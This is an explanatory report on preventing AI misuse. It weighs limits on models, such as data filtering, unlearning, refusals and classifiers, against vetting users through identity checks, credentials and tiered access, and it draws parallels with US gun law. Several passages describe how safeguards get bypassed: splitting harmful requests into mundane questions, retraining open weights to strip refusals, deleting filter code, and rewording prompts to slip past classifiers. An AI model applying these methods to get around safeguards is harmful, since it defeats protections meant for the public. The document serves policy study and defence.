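# Preventing AI misuse: restricting what models can do versus vetting who uses them

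## What is being compared: limits on models and checks on users

Misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) is the intentional use of an AI system to cause harm, as opposed to accidents or faults in the system. Developers and governments have two broad ways to reduce it. They can limit what an AI model can or will do for anyone, or they can check who gets to use it. United States firearm law has long done both. It bans or restricts certain types of weapon for all buyers, and it screens people who want to buy the rest. Researchers have spent decades measuring the effects of those laws and how people get around them, while most equivalent rules for AI are only a few years old.

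A biology student might ask a chatbot which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) uses this question to show that the wording of a request may not reveal whether it is dangerous. A vaccine designer wants the answer because a vaccine has to teach the body to recognise those features, but someone hoping to alter a virus so that the immune system misses it wants the same information. Requests like this are dual-use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes.

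When a vaccine designer and an attacker send the same request, a system that judges only the text will either refuse the designer or help the attacker. Reading the rest of the conversation doesn't help much, because the user wrote that too, and anyone can claim to work on vaccines. An attacker can also get around a refusal, as Wybitul points out, by breaking a plainly harmful request into mundane questions and combining the answers.

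### Limits on the model

A capability restriction limits what a model can or will do for every user. The bluntest version is to withhold the model altogether. A developer can also remove knowledge, by taking hazardous material out of the training data or by trying to suppress it after training. A model that had never learned any virology could not answer either asker's question about surface proteins. Or the developer can leave the knowledge in place and train the model to refuse certain requests. Many developers also add a classifier, a separate program that scans requests or answers and blocks those in a forbidden category.

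These measures differ in whether the knowledge stays in the model. A model that lacks the knowledge cannot reveal it, but one that refuses still contains the answer, and a clever enough request may extract it. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a survey of practice from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, accordingly puts removed knowledge, trained refusals and classifiers under three separate headings. The vaccine designer sees no difference between them, because each one withholds the answer whatever credentials she has.

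The industry's categories do not always match the distinction between limiting models and checking users. The Forum lists sandboxing, which means running a model in a closed environment with little or no access to networks and files, as a form of access control. But a sandbox is a capability restriction, because it limits the model regardless of who is using it. A classifier that blocks an answer also limits the model, but developers can use the same classifier to judge users, as when they close the account of someone whose requests repeatedly trigger it.

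### Checks on the user

User vetting means deciding who may use a model, or one of its functions, based on evidence about the person or organisation. Its simplest component is identity verification, which checks that users are who they claim to be but doesn't reveal what they intend. Wybitul proposes it for moderately sensitive topics, mainly because it leaves a trail for investigators and may deter people who would rather stay anonymous. For topics he considers high-risk, such as viral surface proteins, he would ask for a biosafety certificate. A certificate is better evidence, but it still concerns the person's training and employer more than the purpose of a particular request.

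Know-your-customer (KYC) checks come from banking, where banks must by law identify customers and screen them for risk. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, suggest that AI developers could check users against lists of known scammers and potential terrorists, or against the US Entity List, a government list of foreign parties that face export restrictions. Such screening need not cover every user. One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), provides for KYC screening of users with high output needs. Licensing goes further because someone must get permission from an authority before buying, using or releasing something, so the seller no longer decides alone who is trustworthy.

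Developers can often pursue the same aim by either method. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) describes a developer who does not want a language model to make medical diagnoses. The developer could remove medical text from the training data, which Shevlane calls a software-level control, or vet users and turn away anyone who wants the model for diagnosis, which he calls a procedural one. Removing the data would also deny the model's medical knowledge to novelists and medical historians. Vetting would let them keep it, provided that applicants tell the truth about what they want.

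Withholding a model can turn into vetting if the developer makes exceptions. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic judged its Mythos Preview model too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release, and gave access to only about 40 organisations. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with the approach of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which was putting less weight on restricting what its models could do and more on verifying who got the sensitive capabilities.

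### Why tiered access needs both

Tiered access gives everyone a restricted model and lifts some of the restrictions for vetted users. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks for a working attack on a published software vulnerability, as a security team might do to check that its repairs hold. Ordinary users of GPT‑5.5 get a refusal or an offer of safer help, such as a tool that looks for affected versions. Vetted users get the attack code. If they then ask GPT‑5.5 to run it against a live target, it declines, while GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, a version for a smaller group under stronger verification, complies.

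OpenAI trained GPT‑5.5‑Cyber mainly to be more permissive than GPT‑5.5 and did not intend it to be much more capable. The access tiers therefore differ mainly in what the model refuses to do, while its knowledge is largely the same at every level. The scheme needs both limits on the model and checks on users, because approval would give users nothing extra if the ordinary version did not refuse requests, and without approval the refusals would also block defenders.

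Some limits apply at every tier. Vetted institutions in OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* receive more detailed answers on dual-use biology, but the models still block material associated with weaponization. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) goes further, proposing that nobody should build or deploy a system above a certain boundary, however good the vetting. Below that boundary, users of the most capable systems would have to identify themselves, and the provider would log their activity and could revoke their access.

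### Hosted and open-weight models

Nearly all of these measures require users to reach the model through its developer. Whether they do depends on who holds the model's weights, the numerical parameters it learns in training and uses to produce answers. With a hosted model, the weights stay on the provider's servers, and people send requests through a website, an app or a programming interface. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run a private copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by an international group of experts, describes a spectrum from models that no outsider can access to full publication of weights, code and training data. The developer's ability to supervise use depends on whether people use the model through an interface or download it.

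Shevlane compares hosted access to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. The provider can see which doors people try, cancel a card, or lock a room that turns out to be dangerous. The provider has no such control over a model that people have downloaded. They can copy it, share it and modify it, including its safeguards. Anderljung and Hazell note that users of early versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, could turn off the safety filter by deleting a few lines of code. Refusals trained into a model's weights take more effort to remove, but further training can remove them too.

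*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) is a joint work by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes open-weight models. It explains that KYC checks, filters on requests and answers, and oversight of how customers deploy a model all depend on control of the interface, which a developer gives up when it releases the weights. An open release reaches every kind of user, and the developer cannot admit some and exclude others. Attackers do not all need technical skill, since one competent team can strip the safeguards and repost the altered model for everyone else.

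A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time, but cannot recall them afterwards. Websites that distribute models can delete their copies, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers a significant barrier to casual users, though determined users can still find copies that others saved or reposted. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international concern because the risks cross borders and cannot be reversed.

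Gaps in what a model learned remain after its weights are released. Tse and colleagues count filtering out hazardous training data among the most durable defences available, though a user may supply the missing information later. Vetting, by contrast, no longer keeps anyone out once the weights are published. Z.AI, for example, let vetted security partners examine its GLM-5.3 model first, then widened access through an interface, and published the weights last.

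### The Misuse Chain and the Misuse-Use Tradeoff

Harm can also be reduced in ways other than limits and checks. Anderljung and Hazell place both within a three-stage "Misuse Chain", in which a person acquires the capabilities needed for the misuse, the misuse causes harm, and other people respond. With pornographic deepfakes, which are fake sexual images of real people, a company can intervene at the first stage by building an image generator that cannot produce them or refuses to. A social media platform can reduce the harm by finding the images and stopping their spread, and courts can punish whoever made them. The capabilities needed for misuse can also include things other than AI. Someone with a computer-generated recipe for a toxin still needs the ingredients, which a seller may refuse to supply.

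Anderljung and Hazell would generally prefer to act late in the chain, when more facts are available about what a person did with a model's output. Early measures are blunter, and nearly every attempt to stop bad uses hinders good ones as well. They call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and express it as the product of two ratios:

- Value Ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)
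- Targetedness Ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of legitimate uses caught by mistake) × (average effect on a caught misuse ÷ average effect on a caught use)

(At one point their text defines targetedness the other way up, with use on top. The formula and the rest of the argument put misuse on top, so that a high figure is good.)

Suppose, for illustration, that one request in 10,000 is a misuse, and that a misuse does 1,000 times as much harm as an ordinary use does good. The Value Ratio is then about 0.1. Now add a filter that blocks 90% of misuses and 1% of legitimate uses, with the same effect on each request it blocks. Its Targetedness Ratio is 90 and the product of the two ratios is 9, so the harm it prevents is nine times the value it destroys. If the filter blocked 15% of legitimate uses instead, the product would fall to 0.6, and the value destroyed would exceed the harm prevented.

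A filter that reads only the text can't be improved in this way for the question about viral proteins. If it blocks the question, it blocks everyone who asks, so the Targetedness Ratio is 1. Whether to block it then depends entirely on how many of the askers are attackers and how much damage they could do. Reliable evidence about the user is one way to raise the ratio above 1.

Anderljung and Hazell prefer later measures, but they think intervening on capabilities is justified in some cases, especially where the potential harm is large, later measures are too weak, and a targeted way to intervene exists. *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, a summary of their paper, uses "capabilities interventions" broadly, for measures that shape which systems exist, who can access them and how people can use them. The term therefore covers both filtering a model's training data and banning certain customers.

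Grouping limits on models with checks on users as "capabilities interventions" makes sense for some purposes, since both act before any misuse takes place. A comparison with firearms has to treat them separately, because they require different information and people evade them in different ways. A user can get around a refusal by rewording the request, and around a customer check by using somebody else's name. "Capability restriction" is therefore a narrower term than "capabilities intervention". It covers only limits that apply to every user alike, and user vetting is a separate method.

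### The same division in US firearm law

American gun law has rules of both kinds. A product rule bans or limits a type of weapon or part, whoever the buyer is. For example, a private citizen cannot buy a newly made machine gun, even with a clean record. A purchaser check screens the buyer, and someone with a felony conviction generally cannot buy even a hunting rifle.

The two main federal gun statutes initially took opposite approaches. Foster's *Federal Firearms Laws* explains that the National Firearms Act of 1934 targeted the types of weapon that gangsters commonly used at the time, while the Gun Control Act of 1968 aimed to keep firearms away from "prohibited persons".

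According to *National Firearms Act*, an overview by ATF, the federal firearms agency, the 1934 Act did not ban machine guns but required their registration. It also put a $200 tax on making or transferring them, which was then considered severe. The same rules covered silencers and short-barrelled rifles and shotguns. Registration ties a weapon to a named owner, so even this product rule included a small element of purchaser checking. In 1986 Congress went further and prohibited the transfer or possession of machine guns, with exceptions for government agencies and for weapons lawfully held before May 19 of that year. The law defines a machine gun by its function, as a weapon that fires more than one shot for a single pull of the trigger. The definition also covers small devices that convert an ordinary pistol or rifle to automatic fire, as Cohen and Long (2025) note in *Firearms*.

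"Assault weapon" has no settled meaning. Cohen and Long found more than 100 bills in Congress that would have banned assault weapons or the parts to make them. Some bills identified the weapons by make and model, some by military-looking features such as a pistol grip or folding stock, and others by parts that speed up firing. The 1994 federal ban covered certain semi-automatic weapons, which fire one bullet per pull of the trigger and reload themselves. It also covered large-capacity magazines, meaning devices that feed cartridges into a gun and hold more than ten rounds. The ban lapsed in September 2004 (Krouse 2012, *Gun Control Legislation*). Several states have their own assault weapon bans or magazine limits.

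Purchaser checks begin with the list of prohibited persons, which includes people convicted of crimes that carry more than a year in prison, fugitives, and people whom a court has committed to a mental institution. Congress later added people convicted of domestic violence misdemeanours. At first the law relied largely on buyers to declare their own status. The Brady Act of 1993 required licensed dealers to run background checks, which they now do through a national database, the National Instant Criminal Background Check System. Federal law does not require a check for private sales between residents of the same state, though some states do. Some states also have permit-to-purchase laws, which require buyers to pass a background check and get a licence before buying a gun.

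## The case for limiting what models can do

Developers who vet the users of an AI model can check for felony convictions and see from a biosafety certificate where a scientist trained, but these records don't show what someone plans to do. A scientist who earned the certificate honestly may decide to do harm years later, and a thief can steal an approved account. Each approval carries some chance that the capability will reach an attacker, and the total chance grows as the developer approves more people. Limiting the model itself protects against all of these risks, because if no version can help design a pathogen, it doesn't matter who is using it.

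Limiting what a model can do is also practical because users don't have to show identification, and nobody has to judge whether an amateur without an institution deserves the same access as a professor.

The case for limiting what models can do is strongest when a model lacks the capability altogether, but most limits in use only hide the capability. The Frontier Model Forum reported in 2025 that developers relied more on safeguards around a deployed model than on removing knowledge from it.

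### When a restriction is worth its cost

Anderljung and Hazell set three conditions for acting on capabilities: later measures are weak, the harm is severe, and the method spares legitimate use. These conditions are also a test of limits on models alone.

Nuclear weapons are their clearest example of a threat for which the alternatives to restricting access are weak. Defending against a nuclear weapon is difficult and threatening retaliation risks escalation, so states try to keep others from getting one at all. Chemical weapons are similar in their view, because an attacker has so many possible targets, and the same reasoning extends to engineered pathogens. Hacking fits less well, because software owners can repair a flaw before an attacker uses it, and the AI that finds flaws for attackers can also find them for owners.

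Some tools do more harm than good overall. One example is DeepNude, an application that digitally undressed people in photographs. Society would lose nothing if a restriction made it useless. Drug discovery tools are a harder case because their benefits may well exceed their harms. In 2021 two researchers took MegaSyn, a program that generates candidate drug molecules, and reversed the setting that penalised toxicity. Within a few hours, the program had generated more than 40,000 toxins on a 2015 MacBook, some with a higher predicted lethality than the nerve agent VX. Anderljung and Hazell conclude that harms this severe justify spending a good deal on a restriction precise enough to spare ordinary drug research.

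Spear phishing, which means sending fraudulent messages tailored to their victims, does not meet the condition about legitimate use. A convincing fraudulent email reads much like a marketing email, so a model that cannot write the fraudulent kind will struggle to write marketing emails too. Filters on image generators can miss harmful requests and block harmless ones. Anderljung and Hazell point out that a user might get a violent picture by asking for a horse lying in a puddle of red liquid, while a crude filter might reject any prompt containing "breast stroke".

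Biological and chemical weapons therefore easily meet the conditions on harm and weak alternatives, and hacking partly meets them. Whether a restriction can spare legitimate users depends on how the developer builds it.

### Filtering the training data

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. Data filtering removes hazardous material from that text before training starts.

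In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built such a filter for biology that could help someone make a weapon. They had a language model list the key terms in about 24,000 documents on the subject. The filter flagged any training document with two or more of those terms. In the milder version, a small classifier then checked some of the flagged documents and restored those it classified as harmless. The strictest version removed every flagged document without this check, which cut about 8% of the main training text and 9% of the text for the final stage.

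The team then trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered text and some on the full set. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a collection of multiple-choice questions that are harmless in themselves but cover knowledge close to bioweapons work. A model can score 46% on this test by always choosing the longest answer, compared with 25% for random guessing. So the team discarded questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a harder format in which the model never sees the choices side by side. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance. On general knowledge and reasoning, they did about as well as the unfiltered model.

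To test whether the gap would last, O'Brien and colleagues retrained the filtered models, as an attacker might, on 305 million tokens of biothreat-related text over 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this retraining as models with safeguards added after training. But when the team gave a filtered model a relevant scientific abstract and asked about it, the model answered well. A filtered model with a web search tool could therefore use information it had never learned. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with the same search tool could look the material up directly, so the model would add little.

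Filtering also deprives honest users of some useful knowledge, and how much depends on how precisely the developer filters. *Deep Ignorance* removed whole documents, including any harmless paragraphs in them. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and treated the rest of biology as knowledge to keep. After token filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering whole documents was equivalent to reducing computing power by a factor of only about 30. The token-filtered model scored near chance on medical exam questions and slightly worse than normal on biology, and showed no loss in other subjects.

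That restriction is well targeted by Anderljung and Hazell's standard, at least for a subject with its own vocabulary. But it applies to everything within the subject, so a doctor would find the model as useless there as a poisoner would.

Filtering looks less durable when measured by the cost of undoing it than by the number of training steps required. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 in computing. Their figure assumes that the attacker already has suitable texts and knows how to retrain a model, but some attackers lack both the texts and the knowledge.

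Their own experiment used protein models, which learn from amino-acid sequences much as chatbots learn from text. Developers usually publish the weights of such models. The team trained versions from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. One test was to predict how a mutation would affect a protein. On viral proteins, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones between the smallest size and the largest. On other proteins, the two improved almost equally. Retraining the filtered models on the missing sequences restored the lost performance. The most expensive case took 12 to 20 hours on a single H100, a standard AI chip, and cost $47 to $79.

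The filter mainly weakened predictions for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and hardly changed those for the influenza family. A developer who reported only the average would give a false impression of safety for influenza.

Researchers disagree about whether filtering will become more or less effective as models improve. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models lost more capability from filtering and that the lost capability was harder to restore. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) suggests the opposite trend. Its experiments covered five domains, including chess, and models of up to 7 billion parameters. Models learned part of a withheld skill from the rest of their training text, and the better they became in general, the less data they needed to learn the remainder.

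It is also unclear why filtered models resist retraining. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) shows that adjusting some of a model's parameters in a single pass can slow retraining without removing any data or changing the model's answers. The resistance reported in *Deep Ignorance* may therefore come partly from how the parameters happened to be arranged, as well as from the missing knowledge.

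If developers filter dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data, the model will still lack that knowledge after its weights are public, until someone supplies it. Finding and using the right texts may be a serious obstacle for a lone novice, but a competent team that already has them could retrain the model in a day.

### Unlearning

Retraining a large model from scratch is expensive, so developers would like to remove knowledge from a finished one. Unlearning is further training that makes a model worse at one subject and is meant to leave the rest intact. A method called RMU pushes the model's internal representation of hazardous text towards a random pattern while holding its representation of other text steady. The model's answers on the subject become useless, but much of the knowledge seems to remain, because a little more training brings it back.

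Rathi and Radford directly compared RMU, an unlearning method, with filtering the training data. Their RMU-treated model started further behind on medical text than the filtered models but needed less training to catch up with the unfiltered model. The best token-filtered model needed 13 times as many tokens as the RMU-treated model to catch up, and the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many. The chess experiments in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* fit this pattern. Models that had never trained on a skill needed 5 to 20 times as much data to acquire it as models that had learned it and then lost it.

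O'Brien and colleagues tested a related technique, circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful text. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid it, though the articles had nothing to do with bioweapons. A company that adapted such a model to its own paperwork could therefore remove the safeguard by accident. The filtered models still lacked bioweapons knowledge after the same retraining.

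Circuit breaking stopped models from using hazardous passages that the user supplied, which filtering had failed to do. Combining the two gave the best protection overall, but no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the passages.

Newer methods try to make removed skills harder to restore. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) first identifies the parts of a network that would change most if someone retrained it on the forbidden subject. It then pushes those parts into a range where further training barely changes them. *DETER* (2026) starts earlier and alternates ordinary training with short bursts of suppression, so that the model never builds up the skill in the usual way. This approach is meant to address a weakness of filtering training text. The text left after a mild filter still teaches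 some of the dangerous subject, while a stricter filter also removes more of the wanted skills.

### Refusals and classifiers

Refusal training leaves harmful knowledge in the model. The developer shows a finished model many harmful requests paired with refusals, or rewards it for declining such requests. The model then refuses legitimate users as well as attackers.

Once a model's weights are public, people can soon remove its refusals. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* collects several demonstrations, including one in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat for under $200. Some models rarely refuse to begin with. British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying to write working exploits (code that takes advantage of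 software flaws), according to NIST, the US standards agency.

A model with filtered training data can still learn to recognise and refuse dangerous questions, but this depends on how the data is filtered. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The best token-filtered model refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, with no notable rise in refusals elsewhere. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think the task was easy for the token-filtered model because it only had to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text. That model was poor at telling one medical specialty from another, so a developer could not use this method to set different rules for different forbidden topics.

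Some classifiers monitor the model's internal activity while it writes, as well as requests and answers. A developer can update a classifier without retraining the model and set the classifier to block only a narrow class of outputs. For a drug discovery model, Anderljung and Hazell suggest blocking compounds above a certain toxicity, with an approval process for researchers working on antidotes.

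Small programs can recognise a topic quite well. The classifier Rathi and Radford built to sort training text scored 0.89 at picking out medical tokens, on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. Recognising a user's purpose is harder, so classifiers hinder legitimate users about as much as refusals do. Rathi and Radford note that simple tricks of wording get past classifiers, and anyone who runs downloaded weights can leave the classifier out.

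### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Most of the filtering experiments have used small models and targeted factual knowledge. In October 2026, Moonshot AI tried filtering on hacking, in a model of about 3 trillion parameters whose weights it planned to publish. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the stage that follows the initial training on raw text.

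Moonshot had noticed that the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws during this extra training, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced the skill to security material mixed into the general text for the middle stage of training, and to a set of security tasks in the reinforcement learning, where the model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

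Moonshot then compared the released version with one trained without the removal. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, with its defences switched on. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. The unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version 81%. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%.

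The share of tasks the model failed doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, which matters to an attacker who needs one particular exploit to work. But the released version kept 48 of the 57 percentage points that the unfiltered version had gained over Kimi K3. About five-sixths of the improvement in hacking remained even though Moonshot had removed the material on hacking.

The most likely explanation is that exploiting software is mostly an application of programming skill. To find a flaw in the Linux kernel, a model has to follow how a large program uses memory and carry out a long plan, and the same abilities help a programmer fix the flaw. Virology is different because an attacker needs specific facts that a model rarely learns while learning other things. If this explanation is right, filtering is much better at separating harmful knowledge from general knowledge than at separating harmful skills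 from general ones.

Moonshot's comparison is not conclusive, though, because the removal came late. K3.1 Pro started from Kimi K3, which already had some hacking ability, and security writing from the initial training may account for part of the remaining 81%. Showing how far programming alone leads to hacking would require a model trained from the beginning without such material, which would be very expensive at this scale.

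AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot also did not want its open weights to push the frontier of hacking ability further. This is a more modest aim than making the model harmless. On Moonshot's test, the removal lowered K3.1 Pro's score from above to below the 85.7% scored by a rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, so an attacker with access to both models gains little from the new one. But a limit based on what others have already released rises whenever they release something stronger, so it does not cap the hacking ability that anyone can download.

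### Models bounded by design

A more thorough way to keep a dangerous skill out of a model is to make the whole model less capable. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, dated September 2026, proposes this for the lowest of its three tiers, AI for Learning. This tier would serve students, teachers and members of the public who want to understand how AI works and where it fails. According to the proposal, a small model would give them most of the educational value of the most capable one, with far less potential for misuse. Developers could publish the weights of these small models, and people could use them anonymously.

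The proposal assigns each system a tier on four scales: how capable it is, how independently it can act, how serious the consequences are in its field, and its developer's stated purpose for it combined with its demonstrated safety. The system's overall tier is the highest it receives on any scale, so a developer could not get a powerful system into the bottom tier by calling it educational. The safety evidence would include whether a model's safeguards survive deliberate retraining. An independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, would certify the result.

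This avoids the problem Moonshot ran into, because a model that is weak at programming is also weak at hacking. But it also makes the model less capable in general for every user of the tier. Under the proposal, this loss is acceptable only because people who need more capability can apply for a higher tier.

Size alone would be a poor guide to danger. The largest protein model in Maiwald and colleagues' study had 3 billion parameters, about a thousandth as many as Kimi K3.1 Pro, and MegaSyn ran on an old laptop. Both do work that could contribute to a weapon. The scale for consequences should move specialised biology models into a higher tier, but that requires someone to recognise the hazard in a small model before its weights are public.

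### The cost to defenders

Developers of vaccines and antidotes need much of the knowledge that filtering removes, and security teams need to write exploits to test their fixes. The Frontier Model Forum warns that removing all dual-use material would make a model far less useful in science, medicine and security. Attackers may also be able to get the same help elsewhere, in which case the restriction hinders only defenders.

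Token filtering suggests that better technique can avoid some of this loss. Developers could also keep the knowledge separate from the model. O'Brien and colleagues observe that a filtered model can still use information it is given, which is a weakness when an attacker supplies the information but useful when the developer controls the supply. A company could host a filtered model for everyone and connect it to a database of dual-use research only for trusted users.

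*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes GRAM, a method that separates sensitive knowledge within the network by adding modules and training each one to specialise in a sensitive subject. Deleting the virology module when the model runs leaves a model close to one that was never trained on virology. The developer can therefore train once and serve both versions. The team tested GRAM on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the results were close to those of data filtering.

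Since GRAM imitates data filtering, it probably has the same trouble removing hacking skill. If most of that skill comes from general programming, it will be stored in the main network, and deleting a cybersecurity module won't remove it.

Both proposals answer the objection for hosted models if the developer can tell which users to trust. They help less with open weights, because the developer can publish only one version. Moonshot argues that open models let more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that seldom get a security review. But restricting an open model limits the volunteers who maintain those systems as well as the people who want to break into them.

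## The case for checking who uses them

Supporters of user vetting start from the problem that limits on a model apply equally to the volunteer who maintains old software and the person trying to break into it. They argue that the harm from a dual-use request depends on who is asking and why, so a developer needs evidence about the user from outside the conversation.

Better filters would not replace that evidence, because even a filter that nobody could trick would have to rely on the user's own claims. Wybitul treats the lack of evidence as a separate problem from jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into answering a request it would normally refuse. An identity document or a professional certificate is harder to fake than a user's claim, because someone else vouches for it.

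OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) applies similar reasoning to hacking. Risk depends on the user and the level of access as well as the model, so the company wants to widen access as it gathers evidence about each user. It adds that deciding centrally who gets to defend themselves would be neither practical nor appropriate.

### Wybitul's access-control framework

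Under Wybitul's framework, a model refuses sensitive requests by default, but users can unlock particular categories of knowledge by presenting credentials. Experts in each field would first sort topics into categories by risk. Biologists could adapt existing scales, such as the biosafety levels that set how securely a laboratory must handle an organism. But those scales rate whole organisms, while a chatbot user asks about one small step, so the experts would have to divide work on a dangerous pathogen into components and judge how often each one serves harmless and harmful ends. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a precedent, since it lists precursor chemicals as well as finished agents. Wybitul concedes that some harmful knowledge may not divide so neatly, because honest researchers may need every piece of it.

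Each category then requires a credential. For moderate-risk topics, users would verify their identity through commercial services, which charge a one-time fee of under $2 per user. For high-risk topics, developers would rely on existing certificates so that they don't have to judge scientists themselves. This shuts out researchers in countries that issue no equivalent certificate, so Wybitul suggests approving them manually in the meantime.

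The system also has to recognise which category an answer belongs to while the model is writing it. Training a separate model for each set of permissions would be the most secure method, but a developer might have to maintain dozens of versions. Adapting existing classifiers would be quicker. However, a classifier has to be fast and is often less capable than the model it monitors, so an attacker may be able to get the model to write something the classifier doesn't recognise.

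Wybitul suggests storing each category's knowledge in a small expert module inside the network. When the virology module switched on, an outside program would check whether the user had permission and stop the answer if not. An attacker who kept the module off to avoid detection would lose the knowledge stored in it. In 2025 Wybitul described this as entirely theoretical. The GRAM experiments have since shown that developers can confine a subject to a removable module, at least in fairly small models, but using a module's activity to trigger a permission check is a further step.

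The system's response would depend on how confident it was. If an answer clearly fell into a restricted category, the user would get a refusal and a note naming the missing credential. In a borderline case, the model could write the answer while the system logged the exchange and reviewed it before the user saw it. Users who kept breaking the rules could face tighter restrictions.

A developer could begin by requesting credentials only where the model would otherwise refuse, so that some honest users would gain access and none would lose it. Safety would hold as long as the credentials stopped nearly all attackers. Wybitul thinks developers can make them strict enough to do so, but he has no measurements to support this view.

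Stopping attackers who assemble a harmful answer from mundane questions causes more inconvenience, because the developer has to require verification for knowledge that anyone can get today. To estimate the maximum inconvenience, Wybitul imagined a crude system that required verification for every question about pathogens. He took a dataset of one million anonymised conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, and counted the topics whose labels contained word fragments such as "virus", "patho" or "immune". They made up 0.85% of the total. Biology as a whole made up 2.98%.

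The 0.85% figure may be too high for the general public, since the search terms also caught neuroscience and cell biology. It may be too low for Claude's users as a whole, because the dataset covered only free and Pro accounts, not business customers. Drug companies presumably ask about pathogens more often than the public does.

For comparison, Wybitul notes that Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen requests and answers, wrongly refuse about 0.5% of queries. A wrongly refused user gets no answer, while a user with a credential has to show it only once. On that view, 0.85% is a small burden. But it would fall mostly on people who work or study in biology, and for a student who can't get a biosafety certificate, the check would amount to a refusal.

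Most of the framework remains untested. Wybitul calls it a high-level proposal and says nobody had tried these answer-sorting methods on risk categories. He recommends partial rollouts to measure the effect on users before a full launch.

### What AI developers could borrow from banks

Banks have vetted customers for decades, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, takes them as a model. The US Bank Secrecy Act requires a bank to form a "reasonable belief" that it knows each customer's true identity. Banks do this by checking government-issued documents and lists of suspected terrorists. They look more closely at riskier customers, asking who ultimately owns a company or searching the news for links to crime. US guidance similarly recommends that companies selling synthetic genes screen each order and also confirm that the buyer is a legitimate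 member of the scientific community.

The paper suggests that AI developers could run the same checks on people who want dual-use capabilities, and could also review their past requests. A long record of harmless requests counts in a user's favour, while earlier attempts to get around safeguards count against them.

The developer could also ask users to state their intended use, much as universities review plans for dual-use research, and then check whether later requests match it. This partly answers the complaint that a certificate shows someone's training but not their purpose. If a researcher applied to study plant diseases and then began asking about human viruses, the developer would have a reason to look closer. Banks watch for similar signs, such as a sudden rise in activity or a change in who owns an account.

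Banks in the United States must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day. Some customers split their payments to stay below the limit, which is also a crime. An attacker can similarly break a harmful request into mundane questions, and a developer can see the pattern only by connecting the questions to one person. Knowing who a user is therefore has some value even when it doesn't reveal the user's intentions, though only if the attacker does not spread the questions across several accounts.

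Developers also have to choose when to check. They could give approved users a separate, secured connection to the full model and everyone else a version without the dual-use capability. Or they could give everyone the same model and check permission only when a request involves that capability, so the check would bother fewer people. The DeepMind paper describes access control for AI as an emerging area with many unexplored options.

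A cruder version of know-your-customer checks would keep the safeguards on for new, anonymous accounts and lift them for business customers, with extra verification for people such as virologists. Even this would make bans harder to evade, because replacing a verified account requires passing the identity check again, while anyone can replace an anonymous account in minutes.

### Exclusion, deterrence, traceability and revocation

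The arguments for vetting combine four benefits that need different kinds of evidence. Exclusion keeps dangerous people out, but it works only if the evidence distinguishes them from everyone else. A passport does that badly, since most people who go on to commit crimes have one. Deterrence discourages people who could pass the check but fear the consequences of giving their name. Traceability lets investigators connect misuse to a person, which takes records of what users did as well as their names. Revocation ends someone's access, and it works only if the developer notices the misuse and can keep that person from returning.

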